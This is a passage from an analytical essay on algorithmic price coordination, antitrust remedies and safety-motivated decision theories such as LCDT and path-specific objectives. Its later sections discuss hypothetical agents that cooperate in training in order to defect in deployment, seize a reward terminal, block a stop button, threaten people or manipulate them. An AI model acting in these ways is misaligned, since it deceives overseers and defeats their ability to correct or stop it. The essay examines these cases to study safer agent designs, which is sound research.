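So engineers can build this kind of restriction into a learning system, and it will hold regardless of the training data. It is less clear whether this is the right restriction for a pricing program.

### Banning strategic pricing

Wright and Leyton-Brown proposed their definition to describe how people play games, not to regulate sellers. Suppose a regulator nevertheless used it to ban strategic pricing programs.

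The ban would cover even sellers that ignore responses. Suppose the rival's cost rises from 0 to 3 per unit. This doesn't change the first seller's profit at any given pair of prices, so its best response is still p₁ = (12 + p₂)/4. The rival's best response becomes p₂ = (18 + p₁)/4, and the equilibrium prices rise from 4 and 4 to 4.4 and 5.6. The first seller charges 0.4 more because it forecasts a higher price from the rival. It takes that price as fixed, so its conjectured response r is zero throughout. But it still counts as strategic, because it maximises its own profit and its price changed only because the rival's payoffs did. The ban would therefore prohibit the calculation that defines the competitive benchmark.

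A seller could comply by guessing its rival's price. If it assumes the rival is equally likely to charge any price from 0 to 6, the average is 3 and the seller's best response is to charge 3.75. This is level-1 reasoning about a random level-0 player. It is nonstrategic under the 2022 definition because no change in the rival's payoffs can affect the seller's price. The seller may therefore have a belief about its rival, as long as it does not derive that belief from the rival's incentives.

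The ban would also allow sellers to charge the cartel price. The max welfare rule is elementary, and "welfare" here covers only the players, which excludes customers. The sellers' combined profit is greatest when both charge 6, so two programs that followed the rule would charge 6 without anticipating anything. A seller seeking only its own profit would gain by undercutting, but an owner might still install the program if it expected the rival to install one too.

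Another permitted rule is harder to dismiss because it depends only on the seller's own profit. A program that assumes its rival will match whatever price it chooses (the case r = 1) charges 6. Turner and Breyer thought no court could forbid this kind of reasoning. But the program uses only its own payoffs, so it is elementary. *Models of Level-0 Behavior* includes a rule of this type, "max symmetric", in its list of nonstrategic features. In symmetric games, this rule favours the action that has the highest payoff if everyone chooses the same one.

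The table classifies five ways of choosing a price in the two-seller example. The last, from the earlier discussion of consistent conjectures, is to work out the rival's actual reactions from its payoffs.

| How the seller chooses | Price | Strategic under the 2022 definition? | Expects the rival to respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts the rival's price from its payoffs and takes it as fixed | 4 | Yes | No |
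| Assumes any price from 0 to 6 is equally likely | 3.75 | No | No |
| Maximises combined profit | 6 | No | No |
| Assumes the rival will match | 6 | No | Yes |
| Works out how the rival will react | 4.39 | Yes | Yes |

All four combinations of answers occur, so neither property implies the other. Wright and Leyton-Brown ask whether an agent takes account of other agents' incentives. Antitrust lawyers use a sense of "strategic" closer to that in LibreTexts' *Games and Strategic Behavior*, a textbook chapter in which strategic participants recognise that their choices will affect others' choices. To fit the antitrust complaint, a definition would have to limit what an agent assumes about the effects of its own action, as LCDT does, but would not need to limit the agent's use of other agents' payoffs.

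Even that would not exclude the seller that maximises combined profit, since that seller makes no assumption about its rival's response. To reach the competitive benchmark, a seller has to ignore responses and pursue only its own profit. Economists normally take the second requirement for granted, which makes it easy to overlook, but a programmer can give software any objective.

### All games, but only one round

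The definition classifies a rule by what it would do in every possible game. A program that always charges 4 is nonstrategic, while one that solves for the equilibrium and gets 4 is strategic. As long as costs and demand in this market stay the same, nobody could tell them apart by their prices.

Wright and Leyton-Brown discuss a similar case, the two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. An agent can find its equilibrium play in such a game from its own payoffs alone, by choosing the option with the best worst case. A rule that does this is elementary, but it treats every game as zero-sum, so an agent using it would choose poorly in a market where both sellers can gain from higher prices. Any outside test based on the definition would therefore have to include games other than the one the agent normally plays.

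The definition also covers only games in which everyone acts once and at the same time. Nobody can respond to anyone else in such a game, which is largely why the definition covers forecasts but not anticipated responses. d'Eon and colleagues say that sequential games will require new definitions of nonstrategic behaviour.

One candidate for repeated games comes from *Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents* (2024), which calls an agent's policy "non-responsive" if it does not depend on the other players' past actions. The paper looks for equilibria in such policies partly because threats and collusion can support many of the other equilibria in repeated games. Requiring non-responsive policies would rule out the grim trigger and price matching. But the requirement is much too broad, because it would also stop a seller from reacting to its rival at all. And a seller that knows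 its rival copies its price could still charge 6 every day for that reason.

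## Can pricing software be ordered to do what managers cannot?

Turner's and Breyer's objection to a remedy was about human managers. Some scholars argue that it no longer holds when software sets the price, because a court can have a program inspected and rewritten.

### Inspecting the program instead of the manager

In 2018, the economist Joseph Harrington proposed that the law prohibit pricing programs with particular properties, so that a court would no longer have to find an agreement between their owners. Sethi quotes his remark that courts cannot get "inside the heads of managers", but a program's code contains its strategy. Experts can read the code, or run it on data to see which prices it sets. The proposal works only if the properties that keep prices high can be separated from the ones that make pricing software useful, and Harrington thinks they mostly can.

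Francisco Beneke and Mark-Oliver Mackenrodt come closest to answering Breyer. In a 2021 article that Sethi also quotes, they suggest that a court could prohibit a firm's program from matching price increases and from raising a price "because of an expectation that other companies will follow suit". The second prohibition would ban the use of an anticipated response. If a program works as the FTC says Amazon's Project Nessie did, an engineer could comply by removing the step that predicts whether rivals will follow.

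Davis and Reddy would have firms keep a record of how their software reached each price. When growing demand raises both sellers' prices from 4 to 5 in the running example, the records might show that each program was responding to its own sales. A court could hold missing records against a firm. Writing in 2020, Davis and Reddy admit that AI systems did not keep such records. They also agree with Posner that an injunction would be hard to frame, and they would rely mainly on triple damages. They also worry that firms would keep a person just involved enough in pricing to qualify for the more lenient treatment of human decisions. If that became common, Davis and Reddy would extend the prohibition to everyone.

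Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting chair of the FTC, objected in 2017 to treating software any differently from people. She suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob" and checking whether the conduct would still be illegal. By that test, a program may watch a rival's prices and match them, because a person may. Sethi replies that a court can examine a program's inner workings, which it can't do with a person.

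### Three scenarios, three kinds of proof

Sethi argues that existing law allows this. American courts sometimes find a "tacit agreement" when firms coordinate through a practice that has no good business purpose and that a court can order them to stop. In the early 1990s, for example, airlines posted planned fare increases in a shared database and delayed them until rivals had matched. A 1994 settlement ended most of these advance announcements without telling any airline what to charge. Sethi thinks courts should treat the use of a collusive pricing program the same way. What a plaintiff would have to prove depends on the program, and Sethi distinguishes three scenarios, using names from Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke.

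In the *Predictable Agent* scenario, a programmer writes the pricing rule by hand. Experts would read the code to see whether the firm's price depends on a rival's behaviour, and a court could then order the firm to switch the program off or delete it. This test is too broad. Sethi justifies it by saying that competitive firms take the market price as given, which is true only when many firms sell identical products. A program containing the best-response formula from the two-seller example would fail the test, even though two sellers that both use it end up charging 4.

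In the *Digital Eye* scenario, programs learn their strategies by trial and error and may contain no readable rule. Experts would run a copy of the program in a simulated market, force its rival to cut the price, and see whether the program punishes the cut and later returns to the high price. Deleting a program would not stop its replacement from learning the same strategy, so Sethi would change the training. The training could withhold rivals' past prices from the program or lower its reward whenever its strategy resembles rewarding and punishing rivals.

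In the *Hub-and-Spoke* scenario, competitors all take price recommendations from one software vendor. Sethi adopts a test that Harrington proposed in 2025, in which an economist checks whether subscribers' average price rises with the share of firms that subscribe, after allowing for costs and other influences. Sethi argues that if the vendor advises each client independently, the number of other clients should not affect their prices. If prices rise with adoption, the court would bar the firms from continuing to use that vendor.

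Gal (2023), in *Limiting Algorithmic Coordination*, points out that the result of the simulated-market test depends on how many rivals the simulation includes, what software they use, and how long the program has to learn. Regulators might have to repeat the test whenever the program or the market changed, and a firm could invest in software that later became illegal because of something its competitors did. If a neural network has learned to coordinate, there may be no separate part to remove, in which case the court would have to ban the whole program.

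### A program that only reacts

All of these proposals involve looking for something suspicious in the program. But prices can also rise because of a program that only charges the competitive best response. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, tracked the prices of allergy medicines at five large American online retailers. Two could change their prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly, early on Sunday mornings. The fastest retailers responded quickly to slower rivals' price changes and charged less. Compared with the fastest firm, the daily retailer charged about 10 per cent more for the same products and the weekly ones about 30 per cent more.

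The same two economists, MacKay and Brown, describe the mechanism in a letter to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. They say slower sellers learn that undercutting a fast rival is pointless, because the rival's software will immediately respond with an even lower price, so they keep their prices high. The fast seller can then charge less than they do but still more than it would if everyone set prices at the same time.

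Suppose seller 2 in the running example installs software that always charges p₂ = (12 + p₁)/4, and seller 1 knows this. Seller 1 no longer treats p₂ as fixed. Its profit is

p₁(12 − 2p₁ + (12 + p₁)/4) = p₁(15 − 1.75p₁),

which is greatest when p₁ = 15/3.5, or about 4.29. Seller 2's software responds by charging about 4.07. Seller 1 earns 32.14 and seller 2 earns 33.15, so both do better than the 32 they would earn at the competitive benchmark. Neither seller has agreed to anything or threatened to punish the other. Seller 2 is even charging the price that is best for it given seller 1's price.

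It isn't obvious which seller a ban should apply to. Seller 1 anticipates a response. If it obeyed an order to ignore responses, it would treat p₂ as fixed, and both prices would return to 4. But seller 1 may be a shopkeeper with no pricing software who has noticed that discounts never win customers for long. Seller 2 owns the software that changed the market and gains more from the change, but its program only reacts. A ban on anticipation that applied only to software would then cover neither seller. A court could try to show that seller 2's owner installed the program to discourage seller 1 from cutting its price, but the owner could truthfully answer that any seller would like to respond quickly to its competitors.

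Prices can rise further if both sellers use fast programs. MacKay and Brown give the example of a rule that cuts a firm's price by one cent for every three cents its rival cuts. Suppose each seller's software sets its price at 3 plus a third of the rival's price. Both prices settle at 4.5, and each seller earns 33.75. Neither owner can gain by installing a different rule, because seller 1's profit against this software is p₁(15 − 5p₁/3), which is greatest at p₁ = 4.5.

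The competitive best response, (12 + rival's price)/4, is the same as 3 plus a quarter of the rival's price. The two programs would differ in only one number, and an expert reading the code would need a good estimate of demand to tell which number was competitive. MacKay and Brown warn regulators about this difficulty. The difficulty undermines Harrington's hope that harmful properties will be easy to separate from useful ones, at least for simple rules like these.

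Harrington's test for shared vendors is also unreliable here. A lone user of the follower software charges 4.07, while two sellers that both charge 3 plus a third of the rival's price end up at 4.5. Users' prices therefore rise with adoption, even though each owner chose its rule independently and no vendor coordinated them. Sethi cites a study of German petrol stations as support for the test. Where two stations competed with each other, pricing software had no effect on margins if only one adopted it, but margins rose by 29 per cent if both did. Brown and MacKay, citing an earlier version of the study, say the cause could be either collusion or both stations' commitment to automatic responses.

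It is uncertain how much this matters in practice. Brown and MacKay fitted their model to the five retailers and estimated that differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5 per cent and profits by 10 per cent, compared with all five setting prices simultaneously, but this estimate depends on the model being right. The underlying technology is ordinary. In March 2021, one company offered sellers on Amazon and eBay software that responded to competitors within 90 seconds for $249 a month, or every hour for $79 a month.

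### What a rule could restrict

Regulators could try to restrict what a program knows, how fast it acts, what strategy it follows, or what it shares with competitors' programs.

| What the rule restricts | What it forbids | What it misses | Useful conduct it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals' current prices as an input | Feeding competitors' prices into the program | Programs that infer those prices from their own sales, or assume that rivals will match | Following a falling market, or learning about demand from a better-informed rival |
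| Speed of repricing | Changing prices more often than competitors, or more than once a day | Punishment that arrives a day late | Quick responses to shortages and sudden changes in demand |
| Coded reward and punishment | Instructions to follow price increases and retaliate against cuts | Strategies that a program learns, and followers that only play a best response | Some matching of rivals' discounts |
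| Shared data or a shared vendor | Pooling confidential data, or taking prices from a competitor's supplier | Separate programs that watch public prices | Access to good forecasts for firms that cannot build their own |

Prohibiting rivals' prices as an input would weaken pricing software's response to competitors but not eliminate it. The ban would disable the follower software, which needs a rival's price in order to respond to it, but a seller's own sales also carry information about rivals' prices. If seller 2 charges 4 and its sales fall from 8 units to 7, it can work out that seller 1 has cut its price to 3, provided nothing else has changed. Gal, drawing on Posner, argues that a program might have to ignore its own demand as well before it stopped responding to competitors. In real markets demand fluctuates for many reasons, so this inference would be slower and less reliable than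 reading a price from a website.

Gal worries more that such a ban might do harm, because it would force firms to operate "partially blindfolded". A company deciding whether to develop a better product, for example, needs to know what competing products sell for. A rule could instead let a program give rivals' prices limited weight, but someone would have to set the limit, and Gal finds no economic theory for doing so. In the example, raising the weight from a quarter to a third is enough to make the price uncompetitive, and these numbers are right only for this particular demand. Gal concludes that regulators should probably leave the code alone until economists have better models, though she would still ban teaching a program strategies for coordinating.

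The effect of removing an input also depends on which input it is. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, simulated two sellers whose Q-learning programs changed their prices at random times. They varied the probability that both programs updated at the same moment. They measured collusion as the share of the gap between competitive profits and maximum joint profits that the programs captured. They also forced price cuts to see whether the programs had learned to punish such cuts.

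Programs given the rival's current price colluded strongly even when they never updated at the same time. Programs given only the rival's average price since their own last update colluded only when most of their updates were simultaneous. Programs given no prices could still drift up to high prices together, but this stopped when they updated at different times.

This is a problem for one of Sethi's remedies, which would let a learning program respond to a rival's current or recent price but not to older ones. In the simulations, the programs that colluded most reliably knew only the rival's current price and their own previous price. Conjeaud and colleagues instead suggest that online marketplaces give sellers' software average prices over time, and that regulators consider limits on automated copying of prices from competitors' websites. Buyers could still see every current price. The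 evidence comes from a simple learning method in a simulated market with two sellers, so it supports testing such a policy more than adopting one.

The same results complicate proposals to control how quickly firms change prices. MacKay and Brown suggest that regulators could make firms change their prices on the same schedule, perhaps once a day. This would remove the advantage of seller 2's software, because seller 1's price would expire before the software could respond to it. But Conjeaud and colleagues found that simultaneous updates made learned collusion more likely, so the rule could remove one cause of high prices while strengthening another. It would also do little about deliberate punishment, since retaliating a day later deters price cuts almost as well as retaliating within the hour.

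Some evidence comes from Western Australia, where the FuelWatch scheme has required petrol stations since 2001 to change their prices simultaneously once a day. Conjeaud and colleagues say most academic research links the scheme to higher prices and tacit collusion, although its effect has long been disputed. FuelWatch also made prices easier to see, so the timing rule may not be the cause of any increase. Germany made petrol prices more visible without requiring simultaneous changes, and the researchers cite evidence that competition improved.

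### Making it true that rivals will not respond

Gal considers a remedy that changes the market instead of the programs. When a regulator detects coordinated high prices, it could order one seller to freeze its price for a while. The other sellers would then know that this rival could not respond.

Suppose both sellers are charging 6 and the regulator freezes seller 2's price. Seller 1 can then undercut at 4.5 and earn 40.5 for as long as the freeze lasts, while seller 2 earns 27. Nobody has to order seller 1 to ignore seller 2's response, because seller 2 cannot respond during the freeze. A seller that expects to be frozen also has a reason to lower its price beforehand. The best price at which to be frozen is 4.29, the same price that seller 1 chose against the follower software, because in both cases one seller's price stays fixed while the other plays a best response to it.

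Still, the remedy may be too weak on its own. If the regulator chooses at random which seller to freeze, two sellers charging 6 can each expect to earn 33.75 during the freeze, more than the 32 they would earn by competing. The regulator would also have to recognise a coordinated price, which was the courts' original difficulty. And because the order would stop a firm from cutting its price, a mistaken order would directly harm that firm's customers. Gal offers the freeze as a thought exercise and does not necessarily recommend it.

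### What courts and legislatures have restricted

The actual restrictions on pricing software in the United States mostly concern shared data and shared vendors, though courts have been reluctant to condemn a shared vendor by itself. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled against hotel guests in Las Vegas who had sued over price-recommendation software that several competing hotels used. On appeal, the guests no longer claimed that the hotels had agreed with each other, and the court decided that each hotel's licence for the software did not itself restrain competition. Sethi reads the decision more broadly, as treating such hotels as engaged only in conscious parallelism. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2026.

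Claims against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, have gone further. In December 2023, a federal judge in Tennessee refused to dismiss tenants' claims. Sethi attributes this largely to allegations that landlords who adopted the software began to prioritize higher rents over filling their apartments, which would make little sense for a landlord competing alone. The US Department of Justice brought its own case and announced a proposed settlement in November 2025. The settlement would bar RealPage's software from using competing landlords' confidential data to calculate rents. The company could train its models on confidential data only if the data was at least 12 months old, and would have to remove or redesign features that limited rent decreases or aligned competitors' rents.

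These restrict inputs and certain coded rules, but they do not prohibit anticipating other landlords' responses. A landlord could still use its own software to read neighbouring buildings' advertised rents, predict which neighbours would follow an increase, and raise the rent on that basis.

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers more industries but leaves the same gap. It applies to a "common pricing algorithm", a pricing method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, whether public or confidential. The law prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing anyone to adopt the prices it recommends. It also makes it harder for defendants to win early dismissal. But these prohibitions don't cover a company that builds its own program and coordinates with nobody, however carefully the program predicts rivals'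 responses. New York's 2025 law is narrower and concerns software that collects information from several landlords and recommends rents. Sethi notes that RealPage, which has challenged the law in court, argues it could apply even to setting prices with Microsoft Excel.

The FTC's case against Amazon comes closer to addressing anticipation because it includes a claim about Project Nessie. Sethi reports that this claim survived Amazon's motion to dismiss, but only as a challenge to a single company's conduct under the FTC Act, which requires evidence of anticompetitive intent. According to the complaint, Amazon switched Nessie on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019. If that is correct, a court could easily order Amazon to leave it off. Such an order would stop one program from using anticipated responses, but Amazon's managers could keep making the same predictions themselves.

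## Can a decision rule leave out an agent's influence on other agents?

Even when an engineer can delete the step that predicts rivals' responses, the program still needs a way to choose its price. In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger proposed a general rule for such choices, called lonely causal decision theory (LCDT). They wanted to prevent deception and don't discuss high prices, but their rule is close to a literal answer to Breyer's question of how anyone could order a firm to disregard its competitors' likely reactions.

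### Cutting the links

Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the action whose effects it expects to be best and ignores anything the action is merely evidence of. Suppose a seller tends to cut its price on rainy days, when few customers come. The price cuts coincide with poor sales but do not cause them, so this correlation gives the seller no reason to avoid them.

In a causal diagram, each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. Some nodes are agents' decisions, and others are utilities, the quantities that agents try to maximise. If a rival sees a seller's price before setting its own, the seller's price affects the seller's profit along two paths, one direct and one through the rival's price. A seller that follows causal decision theory counts both paths when choosing a price.

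An LCDT agent changes the diagram before it chooses:

1. It marks every node that is an agent's decision, including its own later decisions.
2. It finds each path from its present decision to a marked node and cuts the last link.
3. It gives each node that has lost a link a fixed probability distribution.
4. It chooses the action with the highest expected utility in the altered diagram.

Because the second step removes only the last link, the agent still considers its effects on everything before that link. For example, a seller that posts its price on a comparison website expects the website to show the new price but does not expect the rival to react to it.

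The distribution in the third step comes from a prior, which is a set of probabilities that the agent assigns to its own possible actions before choosing. If q(a) is the prior probability of action a, and P(b | a) is the probability that the other agent would respond to a with b, the agent assumes that the other will do b with probability

P(b) = Σₐ q(a) P(b | a).

This number is the same for every action the agent considers.

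The agent makes these cuts only while it is choosing. At all other times it can have an accurate model of how others respond to it and keep improving that model. An LCDT seller could correctly tell its owner that the rival follows nine out of ten price increases, but it wouldn't use this fact when setting a price.

### The price depends on the prior

Suppose the rival in the two-seller example always matches seller 1's price, and seller 1 uses LCDT with a prior that its own price will be 6. Seller 1 then assumes the rival will charge 6 regardless of what seller 1 charges, so it charges its best response of 4.5. With a prior that gives equal chances to 4 and 6, it assumes an average rival price of 5 and charges 4.25. Seller 1 charges the price its prior predicted only if that price is 4.

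Shimi and Hubinger admit that it is unclear how an agent should compute its prior, but point out that the prior makes no difference in their test problems. It makes a large difference in this market. If the seller resets its prior to its latest price after every round, its prices fall gradually towards the competitive benchmark. If the prior stays at 6, the seller keeps charging 4.5, and the rival matches it. An owner who wanted the cartel price could set the prior at 12. The program would then assume a rival price of 12 and charge 6, while still ignoring the rival's responses. Anyone who wanted to use LCDT to lower prices would have to control the prior as well as the rule.

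The prior plays no role if both sellers set their prices simultaneously, because the diagram has no arrow from one price to the other. Koen Holtman, a researcher who has worked on similar designs, gave the example of a footballer shooting from so close that the goalkeeper must dive before seeing the shot. LCDT has no link to cut in that case, so the footballer chooses exactly as under causal decision theory. If the goalkeeper remembers earlier shots, however, each shot affects later dives, and LCDT cuts those links. The same is true of repeated pricing, because today's price can affect the rival's price tomorrow.

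### The test problems

Shimi and Hubinger compared LCDT with causal decision theory on a set of small problems. In the easiest, the agent tries to imitate a person who picks one action with probability 1/4 and another with probability 3/4. The agent earns 1 if it picks the same action as the person. Its choice doesn't affect the person's, so both rules correctly select the more likely action. A rule that made agents unable to forecast people would be useless, and this example shows that LCDT agents can still do so.

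In iterated imitation, an agent tries to match a person's action in each round, and it gains by failing on purpose. It knows what the person will do in every round except the last. If it has been wrong in every earlier round, the person copies its final action. Otherwise, the person's final action is random. The last round is worth much more than the others, for example 20 when each of the nine earlier rounds is worth 1. An agent that imitates properly then expects 19, with 9 from the early rounds and an average of 10 from the last, while one that fails the first nine rounds is sure of 20. Causal decision theory therefore recommends failing. An LCDT agent imitates properly throughout because it assumes that its early answers cannot affect the person's last choice.

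LCDT does badly when a person has to approve the agent's action. The agent scores 1 if the person approves and 0 otherwise, but LCDT cuts the link from the action to the person's judgement. Every action then looks equally good, even if the agent knows which one the person wants. For the same reason, an LCDT agent can't usefully ask someone to open a door. If a simple program gives the approval instead, LCDT leaves the link in place and the agent chooses correctly.

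The hardest problem concerns an agent that behaves well in training so that it can misbehave later. The agent passes through N training nodes and then M deployment nodes, without knowing which kind it is at or remembering earlier ones. It can cooperate or defect at each. Defecting in training earns 1, and an overseer then stops the agent. Defecting in deployment earns 4. Cooperating earns nothing and leads to the next node, if there is one. With one node of each kind, an agent that defects with probability d expects to earn

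d + 4d(1 − d),

which is greatest at d = 5/8. (Shimi and Hubinger give 1/3, which is the answer to a standard puzzle with different payoffs.) So the best policy includes some cooperation in training, for the sake of a more profitable defection later.

An LCDT agent assumes that its action has no effect on the overseer, so it has no preference between the two actions in training. In deployment it prefers to defect. Since it can't tell training from deployment, it always defects. Shimi and Hubinger count this as a success because developers will see the misbehaviour in training and can correct it. LCDT removes a reason for the agent to conceal bad goals without improving the goals themselves.

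LCDT's intended use is to imitate HCH, an imaginary adviser. HCH is a person who answers questions with the help of simulated copies of that person, each of whom can consult further copies. An agent that used causal decision theory and could alter its own model of HCH would make the model easier to predict, perhaps by having it always give the same answer. LCDT removes this motive by cutting the links from the agent's decision to the simulated people.

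Shimi and Hubinger also tried several variants of the rule. LCDT[N] lets the agent count its influence through N decisions before cutting the links, but allowing even one decision brings back deliberate failure in iterated imitation. Symmetric CDT also cuts the links between other agents, so a seller using it in a three-seller market would ignore the third seller's response to the second. In two "Nash" variants, one that cuts the agent's links to others and one that keeps them, the agent assumes that others will do whatever hurts it most. With the links cut, the agent in the two-seller example would assume that its rival charges zero, and would charge 3. Shimi and Hubinger thought such paranoid agents would rarely be useful.

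### Which nodes are agents?

LCDT protects people only if the agent's model marks their decisions as decisions. If the model represents a person as a mass of interacting cells, with no node for what the person decides, LCDT cuts no links and the agent can manipulate the person freely. Holtman notes that learned models may also lump a conveyor belt and the people beside it into one node, which someone would then have to separate. Shimi and Hubinger hope that learned models will pick out agents by default, because so much of the text that language models learn from describes agents. Another idea is to train the system to label agents as people do. People tend to see agents where there are none, so the system would mostly err by labeling too many things as agents, which is the safer mistake.

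In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose an experimental test for agency. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if it would choose differently in response to a change in the effects of its actions. A firm is an agent because it would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

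Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is usually on the right. An experimenter moves the cheese to the left in most trials, gives the mouse time to learn this, and checks whether it now goes left. The experimenter then makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. If moving the cheese no longer changes what the mouse chooses, the mouse must have changed its choice earlier because of where that choice would take it. Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure built from such experiments recovers the correct diagram under certain assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every change.

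Under this test, a program that always charges (12 + p₁)/4 is not an agent by itself, because it would keep using that formula even if demand changed and another formula became more profitable. An LCDT seller that relied on the test would therefore leave the link to the program intact, still anticipate its response, and charge 4.29 as before. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that a thermostat by itself is not an agent, but that a thermostat together with its designers is, because they would have built it differently for a different heater. They also say that a learned policy is generally not an agent once training has stopped, although the training process is. To make LCDT work in this market, its designers would have to treat a rival's program and its owner as one agent.

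A hostile agent could also exploit this gap. One commenter on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* pointed out that such an agent could set up a very simple program to reward the LCDT agent for a particular action. The program would not count as an agent, so the LCDT agent would still take its response into account.

### Rewired buttons and a burnt kite

Even if every agent is correctly marked, an LCDT agent can interfere with the effects of other people's choices. In a comment on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Joe Collman imagined someone about to press one of two buttons. An agent that can predict the choice swaps the wires, so that each button does what the other did. LCDT doesn't rule this out, because it cuts only the link from the agent's action to the person's choice, and the swap leaves that choice unchanged. Similarly, a seller using LCDT might put up a billboard that hides its rival's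 price sign, expecting to gain customers even though it assumes that the rival's price will stay the same.

Shimi replied that such an agent would act openly because it assumes that nobody will react, so developers could catch it in training. Collman agreed that the agent would not try to hide the interference but noted that it would have no reason to reveal it either. If developers correct each case they notice, the cases they don't notice will remain. This seems right to me, and this selection would happen even if the agent deceived no one.

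In Collman's other example, a person is flying a kite, and the agent expects the person to move it left, move it right, or wave their arms angrily. The agent considers burning the kite. LCDT requires it to keep the same expectations about the person whatever it does, so it makes the inconsistent predictions that the kite will be gone and that the person will probably go on flying it. Collman argued that the problem is general, since almost any action slightly changes what other people can do. An agent that consistently believed it had no influence on anyone would have to believe it had no influence on anything.

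Holtman answered that a causal model always produces some prediction. In this case, the prediction might be that the person mimes flying a kite that is no longer there. The danger is that a strange prediction leads to a bad decision. Hubinger accepted the inconsistency because it arises only when the agent chooses and does not affect what it learns. Collman then suggested that an LCDT agent might delete itself to free up disk space, because it would assume that its later self would produce the same output anyway. Hubinger thought this was acceptable too, because the agent would also do it in training, where people could see and correct it.

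That reply is reasonable for a system that developers can easily test and restart, but less reassuring where one mistake does serious harm. Hubinger was more worried by Collman's later point that an accurate simulation of HCH would probably contain agents. An LCDT agent would ignore how those simulated agents respond to changes in the simulation, so it might run the simulation badly.

### A false belief or an objective?

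A capable agent might notice that its altered model is wrong. Another commenter argued that any agent able to build a causal model could use the same reasoning to rediscover the links that LCDT had cut. An agent might also get round the cut by looking at past cases. If rivals followed 90 per cent of the earlier price increases in its records, it could count a 90 per cent chance of a higher rival price as a benefit of raising its own.

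Hubinger answered that the agent already knows the links exist and doesn't care about them. On this view, the cut is part of the agent's objective. A person can refuse to win an argument by lying and still believe that lies sometimes work. Likewise, an LCDT seller can know that its rival will follow an increase and still give no weight to the profit this would bring. Using the records to put that profit back into the calculation would break the rule. Hubinger added that an LCDT agent has no reason to replace the rule, because it assumes that changing itself would not affect its later decisions.

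This answers the objection that the agent must be deceived about the world, but it does not show that training would produce an agent with this objective, or preserve the objective as the agent became more capable.

### Planning in a different world

Holtman had already developed a broader family of designs in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021). In these designs, a machine learns about the real world, which Holtman calls the learning world, and uses what it learns to build a planning world that deliberately differs from it. The machine works out the best action in the planning world and then takes that action in the real one. Holtman regards LCDT as one way of building a planning world.

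One of the designs has a terminal through which people can send the agent a better reward function. Suppose the current function rewards making paperclips, and the agent can either make 10 of them or seize the terminal and enter a function that gives a reward of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for any action. An ordinary planner would seize the terminal. In Holtman's planning world, the current reward function determines all future rewards, so the agent gains nothing by seizing the terminal and makes paperclips instead. When people send a new function, the agent follows it from then on.

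In Holtman's general recipe, the designer finds every path that runs from the agent's decision through a given node to its reward, then deletes or redirects arrows until no such path remains. The agent is then indifferent to that node, meaning that its expected reward is the same whatever the node's value. For a pricing program, the designer could draw a planning world in which the rival's price stays at today's level.

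Holtman argues that these planning worlds are more coherent than LCDT's. They mostly describe a world in which the agent's own computer runs different software, which is possible, whereas LCDT's can include impossible events, such as flying a burnt kite. But an agent that is indifferent to the signals from a terminal may still take the terminal apart for scrap metal to make paperclips. An agent with a stop button can also have an indirect reason to block it. It might find that threatening people gets more paperclips made, and that the threats work better if nobody can reach the button.

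### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) presents the approach closest to a training method. It calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a good reward for that part and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Examples include a person's political beliefs and the market price of an asset, which it may be illegal to manipulate. The agent gets credit only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part. The idea builds on *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, a 2016 post in which Jessica Taylor formalised a suggestion by Chris Olah.

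If the rival's price is the delicate part, seller 1 chooses p₁ to maximise

p₁(12 − 2p₁ + p̄₂),

where p̄₂ is an estimate of the rival's price that does not depend on p₁. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways of getting the estimate. A designer can hold the rival's price at its present value, say 6, which leads seller 1 to charge 4.5. A second option is to use a rule for how the price normally moves. If it normally falls by a tenth, the estimate is 5.4 and seller 1 charges 4.35. The most principled option is to simulate what the rival would do if seller 1 followed some trusted default policy. If the default is to charge 4 and the rival matches it, the estimate is 4 and so is seller 1's price. The default therefore does the same work as LCDT's prior, but the designer has to choose it openly.

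These methods let designers name exactly what the agent should not try to influence, so they don't need a general test for agents. The methods also remove intention in a formal sense. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility.

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method in a toy world where a person blocks the short route to an ice cream. The long route earns 1, and the short route earns 10 if the agent first pushes the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates its options as if the person will stay on the path, so it takes the long route. But if it knocks the person into the river by accident, it then takes the short route. It responds to a change in the delicate part without trying to cause that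 change.

In the second test, small neural networks recommended articles to simulated users and earned a reward for each click. Users became more interested in the topics they saw. The researchers regularly replaced the worst networks with copies of the best, and scored the networks as if their recommendations had not changed users' preferences. Over 100 runs, this slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and it added less than 15 per cent to training time.

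It did not stop the drift. Even random recommendations changed what users liked, and accurate ones changed it faster because they kept returning to the same topics. Removing the incentive to influence something is therefore enough only if ordinary side effects are harmless, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call stability. A market where rivals copy one another's prices is not stable in this sense. The two Amazon booksellers' programs pushed each other's prices up without any incentive to do so. For tasks longer than a single step, designers also need a simulation or further assumptions, because they cannot measure by experiment alone how much of an action's effect ran along each path.

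### Responses hidden in the data

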